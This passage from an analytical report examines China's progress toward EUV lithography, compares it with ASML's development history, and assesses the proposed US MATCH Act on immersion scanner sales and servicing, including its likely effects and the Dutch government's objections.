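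A factory also needs masks and photoresist made for EUV. A speck buried under a mask's reflective layers can print the same fault on every chip. Finding such specks often requires an inspection machine with its own EUV light, which can be much weaker than a scanner's, so a source like Langdao Silex's might be useful for inspection long before it is good enough for a scanner. Photoresist could also be a serious bottleneck, since Chinese suppliers sell very little even for immersion lithography.

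Finally, the whole machine has to keep working for most of the hours in a year. Even ASML is still trying to raise the availability of its newest EUV scanners. Chinese groups have published the power and efficiency of their light sources, which a laboratory can measure in an afternoon, but little about how reliably the sources run over months.

### What China's chip leaders think is missing

*Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main unsolved problem is integration, or combining the parts into one reliable machine. Thirteen senior figures in China's chip industry and universities wrote the article, which became widely known in March. They include SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of the memory maker YMTC, the equipment maker Naura and the design-software company Empyrean. According to Pan and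 Chen of Reuters, the article claims that separate Chinese institutions have made breakthroughs in EUV light sources, wafer stages and optics. The group wants the government to solve the integration problem by 2030.

Integration is hard because a source, a stage and a set of mirrors can each pass their own tests and still print badly together. A stronger source heats the mirrors more, so the stages or the optics have to correct for the extra distortion. Each point on the wafer also receives light from many pulses as it passes under the beam. If some laser pulses miss their droplets, or the stage speeds up slightly, the strip being exposed gets too little light and its lines print at the wrong width.

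Wang and colleagues describe ASML as merely the integrator of 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers, and want a Chinese equivalent with the power to allocate money and staff. They call China's present industry "small, scattered and weak", in heise online's translation, and count more than 180 Chinese companies making equipment for wafer factories, according to TrendForce. They also criticise the lack of room for trial and error between suppliers and customers. Some of the authors run companies that could benefit from mergers and more state money, but their account of the problem fits what Reuters found. A year after its completion, the prototype was producing light but no chips.

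Their goals for 2030 are modest. According to heise online, they want secure 28 nm production, stable 14 nm production and a trial line for 7 nm chips, all with Chinese technology. None of these requires EUV. People close to the industry are therefore not counting on EUV production this decade, even though they want the machine to work by 2030.

### ASML's path as a yardstick

ASML took 13 years to get from its first full prototypes to chips in volume production. Reuters dates the company's first working prototype to 2001, but according to ASML's *Making EUV*, that was the year the company assigned a small team to build one. ASML (2006) announced the delivery of the first two machines to research centres in Belgium and New York, after the machines had met imaging and overlay targets. The table adds ASML's intervals to the date the Shenzhen prototype was completed.

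| Milestone | ASML | Years after first prototypes | Same interval from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full prototypes | 2006 | 0 | 2025 |
| First full-field test chips | 2008 | 2 | 2027 |
| First pre-production scanner | 2010 | 4 | 2029 |
| EUV in volume production | 2019 | 13 | 2038 |

China's target of 2028 for working chips is thus plausible by ASML's standard, and 2030 leaves some margin. But at ASML, volume production came 11 years after test chips. The table may also make the Shenzhen machine look more advanced than it is, because ASML's prototypes could print full fields when they shipped, while Reuters' sources claimed only that the Chinese one was making light.

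ASML didn't expect EUV development to take so long. Stoeldraijer's 2009 roadmap planned for one scanner to process 125 wafers per hour in 2012 and another to process 150 in 2013. The first prototype processed only five per hour. ASML's 2010 scanner had a light source of only one watt, and the company later bought the light-source maker Cymer. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

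As a follower, China can avoid some of that delay. ASML spent years not knowing whether any source could become strong enough, while China knows that lasers and tin droplets work and employs people who helped build such sources. It can also accept a worse machine. ASML had to beat multiple patterning on cost to win customers, but SMIC might use an EUV scanner that processes 40 wafers per hour if it had no other way to make denser chips. ASML's plan to increase throughput from 220 to about 330 wafers per hour by 2030, reported by CGTN (2026), has little bearing on whether such a machine would be useful to SMIC.

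But ASML had advantages that China lacks. It could work openly with Zeiss and thousands of other suppliers, and leading chipmakers tested its machines in their factories. It was also already selling excellent DUV scanners when it began developing EUV, whereas China's first immersion scanners are only now reaching customers. Reuters reports that Huawei keeps its teams so isolated that they don't know what the others are working on, which must slow learning and make integration harder.

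Working test chips around 2030 and useful volumes in the mid-to-late 2030s seem more likely than either extreme. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. That motive could explain Langdao Silex's announcement, but it is unlikely to explain the Shenzhen project, which is so secret that its engineers work under false names.

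### Did an ASML scanner reach China?

Separately, Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that a complete ASML EUV scanner might be in China. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* quotes the company's reply that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one. The article reports no evidence for the US concern.

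ASML's statement covers only its own shipments, so it is compatible with Reuters' account of parts arriving through intermediaries. A complete machine would be much harder to smuggle. It weighs 180 tonnes, and according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*, ASML says that there are few EUV scanners and that they need continual maintenance by its staff. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that ASML counted 314 active EUV scanners and 26 decommissioned ones worldwide in a briefing, none of them in China. Decommissioned machines seem the most likely source of EUV parts. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of another Chinese prototype, built around an intercepted Cymer light source, that has also produced no chips.

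Based on the public evidence, China is more likely to have obtained some EUV parts than a working scanner. However, the US government may have unpublished intelligence, and ASML has an interest in denying a breach.

A single working scanner could handle the EUV layers of nearly 9,000 wafers a month on a 5 nm process if it matched an NXE:3800E running around the clock at 60% of its rated speed. It would make about 96,000 exposures a month (220 an hour × 0.6 × 730 hours). A 5 nm process needs about 34 more masks without EUV, which implies about 11 EUV exposures per wafer if each replaces four immersion exposures. Huawei's Ascend 950s for 2026 need about 5,200 wafers a month, although SMIC makes them on a 7 nm-class process.

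Without ASML's engineers and spare parts, the scanner would run far less. At 20% of its rated speed, it could process about 2,900 wafers a month, and a serious fault could stop production because there would be no second machine. SMIC would also need EUV masks, photoresist, and years to develop a process around the scanner. More logic dies would add few accelerators as long as memory is the tighter limit.

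The scanner would be more valuable as a model to copy and for testing Chinese masks, resists and mirrors. SMIC could also use it to develop a 5 nm-class process before China's own EUV machines were ready. The Shenzhen prototype could eventually do some of the same work. If it matched the five wafers per hour of ASML's first prototype, with the same 60% allowance, it could expose the EUV layers of about 200 wafers a month, enough for experiments but not for a product.

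## The MATCH Act: whether to stop selling and servicing immersion scanners

ASML can still sell some immersion scanners to Chinese factories with a Dutch licence, and it services those already there. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop the sales and restrict the servicing. It would give American allies a deadline to adopt the same controls and extend US rules to their companies if they don't.

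The MATCH Act now has a realistic chance of becoming law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a softened version is part of the annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. The House could vote on the defence bill that week, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

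### The bill as introduced

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The bill combines a ban on certain machines with a wider ban on certain buyers.

The machine ban covers equipment that China can't make in large numbers to the standard of the world's leading supplier. It applies to every immersion scanner "regardless of overlay", so the Dutch overlay limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nm would no longer determine what China can buy. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* confirms that the ban includes tools for older chips, so a factory making 28 nm chips for cars would lose access too. The only exception is for existing factories in China owned by companies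 based elsewhere.

The list also includes tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the layers in a stack of HBM. Memory is currently the tighter limit on China's accelerators, so this little-noticed item could affect them sooner than the ban on scanners would.

The buyer ban covers all goods under US jurisdiction, including ordinary spare parts. According to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), it applies to every chip factory run by five Chinese companies: the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. The House text adds all Chinese makers of chip equipment, as well as companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with any of these firms. The ban also covers factories that one of these firms owned only in the past. These provisions respond to new, unlisted companies buying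 equipment for listed ones.

The bill defines servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether on site or remote. The US government would have to refuse licences for all of it, both for immersion scanners in Chinese-owned factories and for any equipment at the covered companies.

The bill sets this timetable, counted from the day it becomes law:

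1. The Commerce and State Departments start negotiating with allied governments at once. Within 60 days, they list the equipment and factories to be covered.
2. Within 90 days, they brief Congress on the negotiations.
3. Within 150 days, they either certify that all allied supplier countries have adopted the controls or name those that haven't. They can postpone this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
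4. For the countries they name, they issue rules that put those countries' exports under US control.

The whole act expires after five years.

The bill uses three tests to reach Dutch and Japanese products. A foreign machine falls under US control if it is the product of American technology, contains even one controlled American part, or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. The third test alone would cover practically any modern machine, because nearly all chipmakers use American software or equipment. The government could also restrict what ASML does with essential American components. ASML's light-source subsidiary, Cymer, is based in San Diego, which gives the United States considerable practical leverage.

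Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* emphasises another change, that the Commerce Department would need Congress to loosen the export controls if they were law. At present, the department can loosen its own rules, for example during trade talks.

### How the bill changed

Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4281* (2026), on 13 April. It has the same basic structure as the House bill but emphasizes diplomacy more. The Senate text published by GovInfo calls a diplomatic agreement, helped by "positive incentives", the best and most sustainable way to align controls. Its deadline is also less rigid. According to PolicyRisk's *S4281*, the two departments must seek a certification within 150 days or document that diplomacy is continuing. The House version requires them to name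 every country that has not fully complied.

Within weeks, Baumgartner softened his own bill with a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which he proposed for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's meeting on 22 April. The committee advanced the bill that day, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. In June, Baumgartner offered nearly the same text as an addition to the defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

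| | House bill of 2 April | Replacement texts of April and June |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Export licences | Always refused | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing | Always refused | Licence required |
| Chip companies covered by name or by reference to an earlier law | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Immersion scanners | All, regardless of overlay | Defined by entries in the US export control list |

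The servicing change is the most important one. Under the April and June texts, the government could let ASML maintain scanners in a factory that makes 28 nm chips while refusing permission for SMIC's 7 nm lines. It is unclear how strictly the government would have to judge applications. Both texts require licences "reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that the presumption of refusal for exports also applies to servicing, or only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike.

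Removing Huawei's name changes little for its advanced factories, because any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips remains covered. Hua Hong gains more because it mainly makes older chips and so could avoid the wider ban on buyers, though it still couldn't buy immersion scanners.

The new definition of those scanners refers to an entry in the export control list but omits one of the entry's conditions. That condition is probably the overlay value, and if so, the new definition still covers every immersion scanner.

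The June text adds consultation with allies and lets officials send some of their findings to Congress confidentially, which could spare an allied government the embarrassment of a public list of offenders.

### Its route through the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so sponsors of other measures often try to attach them to it. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators planned to include the MATCH Act in a package of changes to the Senate's version, despite significant opposition from the technology industry. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

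As late as the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed until the next year. The defence bill came out later that day with the act in it.

Chris McGuire, the former US official who estimated Huawei's chip output, told Reuters that this version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. If the bill keeps the June deadlines and becomes law at the end of December, allies will have until late August 2027 to align, or late October with the extension.

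McGuire also said the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Chinese developers would then depend more on accelerators made in China, while the MATCH Act would make it harder to expand the factories that produce them.

### The scanners already in China

Chinese factories have an estimated 350 immersion scanners. About 90 of these arrived in 2024, so roughly a quarter of the fleet is around two years old.

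Making advanced logic chips requires only a small part of the immersion scanner fleet. By the earlier calculation, SMIC's expected capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in the 7 nm class would need about 30 scanners as fast as ASML's NXT:1980Di, or 9% of the fleet. Most of the others print memory and older logic chips.

All these machines need regular maintenance to stay fast and accurate. The laser fires about 190 billion pulses in a year of continuous use, which wears out its electrodes and optics. The stages, sensors and water system also drift or wear. ASML's engineers replace parts, recalibrate the machine and update the software that corrects its errors.

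An unserviced scanner would probably lose accuracy before it stopped working. If the NXT:1980Di's overlay between machines worsened by a little more than 1 nm, it would no longer be accurate enough for the critical layers of a 7 nm chip. It could still print 28 nm chips, which tolerate much larger errors. Losing service would therefore affect 7 nm production first.

Public evidence on how fast this would happen is poor. *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*, an anonymous guide to the bill, reports that ASML services its Chinese machines about every six months. If those visits are evenly spread, half the fleet would miss a visit within three months of a cut-off. The guide also cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that losing service would "significantly degrade" the fleet within about a year. That phrase could mean anything from a modest loss of accuracy to hundreds of idle machines.

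The table shows how much the rate of scanner loss matters. It assumes that a fixed share of the remaining scanners becomes unusable each month and that factories can move the usable ones to wherever China needs them most. The rates are hypothetical.

| Share lost each month | Scanners left after a year | Time until only 30 are left |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 275 | 10 years |
| 5% | 189 | 4 years |
| 10% | 99 | 2 years |
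| 20% | 24 | 11 months |

Even if China lost nearly half its immersion scanners in a year, it would still have six times as many as SMIC's 7 nm-class lines need. If the government protected those lines, production of older chips and memory would suffer first. Factories could also take parts from some scanners to repair others.

The calculation is too favorable to China in one respect, because not every surviving scanner would be accurate enough to make a 7 nm chip. Scanners are also large and delicate, so they are difficult to move without their maker's help. But SMIC wouldn't have to move many, because it already had more than a hundred DUV machines of its own by early 2023.

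Chinese factories have reportedly upgraded older scanners without ASML, using second-hand parts from the grey market. If these upgrades work well, they weaken the case for both a servicing ban and limits based on overlay, because local workshops could do part of ASML's job. No published measurements show how accurate the upgraded scanners are.

### What a ban would do to China's output

Supporters of the MATCH Act base their case on the fact that China uses foreign immersion scanners to print all of its advanced logic chips. The first Chinese alternative is only now leaving the factory and hasn't been proven in production. The bill would therefore take effect while China is clearly dependent on foreign scanners, which may not be true for much longer.

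Supporters of the act also argue that the present rules put American companies at a disadvantage because their government restricts sales more than other governments do. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, complains that foreign suppliers can "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". The House committee's figures support his point about backfilling: ASML and Tokyo Electron sold much more to restricted Chinese buyers while American companies sold less. But some of ASML's growth was in scanners, which no American company makes, so not all of it was taken from American competitors.

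McGuire exaggerates in his endorsement of the bill when he says that China is exploiting loopholes to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars’ worth of advanced tools". The five largest equipment makers sold China about $23 billion of equipment in 2022 and $38 billion in 2024. That suggests total sales of roughly $90 billion from 2022 to 2024, and much of the equipment went to factories making older chips.

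A ban on sales alone would have little immediate effect on the number of 7 nm-class wafers China makes. SMIC needs about ten more fast scanners for its expected growth in 2027, and it could take them from its older production lines. The effect would grow over several years as China ran out of machines to reassign and the old ones aged.

Memory makers have less room to adjust. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to more than triple its HBM production between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. That growth requires many kinds of new equipment, and the original bill would cut off both CXMT's scanners and its tools for through-silicon vias. A shortage of HBM now limits Huawei's accelerator production, so the ban could hurt China's AI industry more by constraining CXMT than by constraining SMIC.

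A cut in servicing would work faster than a cut in sales. Whether it would reduce the output of advanced chips depends on how freely China can shift its remaining scanners to making them, as the table shows. The clearest early sign would be SMIC's yield. If yields on 7 nm-class chips fell within a year while SMIC's older lines ran normally, supporters would be right that these chips depend on regular servicing by ASML. If the older lines slowed instead, China would be making fewer ordinary chips to protect its production of accelerators.

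The delay before the controls take effect is a serious weakness because China could use it to stockpile scanners, a risk the bill itself mentions. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners worldwide in 2026. If China took the same 70% share as in 2024, it could buy 37 machines in 150 days, or 75 in the 300 days that the softer version allows. SMIC's 7 nm-class lines need less than half of those 75. Dutch officials could prevent much of this stockpiling by withholding licences, and ASML has other customers waiting. But China has rushed to buy before every earlier deadline.

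### Whether a ban would speed up Chinese rivals

ASML calls the bill a bad idea that would accelerate China's own equipment industry, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so $9 billion would be most of its business there. It could sell some of the scanners to other customers, who are already waiting for machines, but it couldn't replace the income from servicing China's installed fleet.

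The argument is sound, even though it serves ASML's interests. Chinese factories have little reason to risk their wafers on scanners from the Shanghai company Aishengna while ASML's are available, and a ban would immediately give them a reason to do so.

The rapid growth of China's other equipment makers under US restrictions also supports ASML's argument. But this growth was strongest in etching and deposition, where Chinese companies already had competitive products.

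Bans on lithography scanners have led China to put great effort into building its own, but progress has been slow. Seven years after China lost access to EUV scanners, there is still no public evidence that its Shenzhen prototype has made a working chip. Immersion scanners are easier to build, and China is much closer to having useful ones, so a ban would probably speed up their development more than the EUV ban did for EUV scanners.

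It is unclear how much a ban would speed up China's scanner development, because the Chinese state already funds that work and pushes chipmakers to buy domestic equipment. Aishengna will probably find buyers for its first 25 machines with or without a ban, and extra demand won't quickly fix the supplier delays that have slowed its production.

The MATCH Act is also meant to slow Aishengna directly, which ASML's argument leaves out. All versions of the House text treat Chinese equipment makers as restricted buyers, and the April and June texts mention lasers and optics among the components that officials should consider controlling. If Japan stopped supplying critical parts for Aishengna's scanner, the company could end up with fewer scanners to sell even as demand for them rose. If Japan refused and the United States couldn't enforce its rules there, ASML's prediction would be much more plausible.

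If, after a ban, Aishengna delivers far more than the 20 scanners it has planned for 2027, and SMIC uses them for the critical layers of 7 nm-class chips, the ban will have helped create the competitor ASML fears. If Aishengna misses its target because it can't get foreign parts, the bill's restrictions on components will have had more effect than the extra demand for its scanners.

### The Dutch objection

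The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill because of its effect on national sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners. 快科技 reports that members of the Dutch parliament support the government and that some want European measures to protect ASML.

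The Dutch government's best argument is that it already controls these machines. Its licensing covers every immersion model that ASML is known to sell to China, and sales of the more accurate ones have stopped. After cooperating this far, the Netherlands can reasonably object when its ally sets a deadline and threatens to overrule it. The bill's third test strengthens the objection, because it covers any machine containing a modern chip and so leaves the Netherlands almost nothing to decide for itself.

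The United States has claimed this kind of authority over Dutch scanners before, but it exempted the Netherlands from its broader December 2024 rule because the Dutch had their own controls. The MATCH Act would allow such an exemption only if Dutch policy had the same practical effect as American policy.

The two governments clearly differ on that test. Dutch officials judge each application for an older immersion scanner individually, and China bought these machines in large numbers in 2024. Whether this was a failure of control depends on which factories received them. If the Dutch licensed the scanners only for 28 nm production and checked that they stayed there, their policy achieves much of what the United States wants at a lower cost to ASML. It doesn't if the scanners went to SMIC's advanced lines. The licensing records would help settle this, but the Dutch government hasn't published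 them in enough detail.

If the United States imposed its rules and Europe prohibited ASML from obeying them, the company would have to break one government's law or the other's. It could hardly defy Washington, since it relies on Cymer's light sources and sells to American chipmakers. A negotiated agreement is therefore in everyone's interest, and the Senate's "positive incentives" may be more likely to produce one than the House's deadline. But the deadline is also useful, because the Netherlands has little reason to give up sales while talks can continue indefinitely.

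### Whether withdrawing service would give away ASML's designs

A pseudonymous lithography engineer objects specifically to ending service because, they argue, this would give China the machines' data and designs. The writer's identity and experience are impossible to check, but the incentives make the argument plausible.

While ASML services a scanner, its owner has good reason not to open sealed modules or bypass the software, since doing so could damage the machine and end ASML's support. Without that support, the owner has to learn how the machine works to keep production running. A servicing ban would put the owners of hundreds of scanners in this position at once, and the Chinese government could order them to share what they found. The scanners also record their own errors and corrections, and Chinese engineers could use these records to learn how ASML achieves its accuracy.

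However, China is already taking ASML's machines apart in the Shenzhen EUV project, and copying them takes more than knowing their design. An engineer who measures every surface of a lens still can't polish another one to the same precision. China would gain most in software, calibration and repair, and less in optics and lasers, where its suppliers are weakest.

Western governments would also lose information if ASML stopped servicing the scanners. Its engineers may notice when a factory moves a scanner or when a line meant for 28 nm chips starts printing finer features, and after a complete withdrawal nobody outside China would know what the 350 scanners were making.

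The United States and the Netherlands can threaten to stop servicing China's immersion scanners, but they can carry out that threat only once. As long as ASML's engineers keep coming, SMIC has to consider what it would lose if they stopped. The licence system in the April and June texts would preserve some of that leverage, because officials could refuse service at advanced factories and keep it available elsewhere. This would work only if ASML's engineers could tell which factories were advanced, and if parts supplied to a 28 nm line didn't end up in a 7 nm one.
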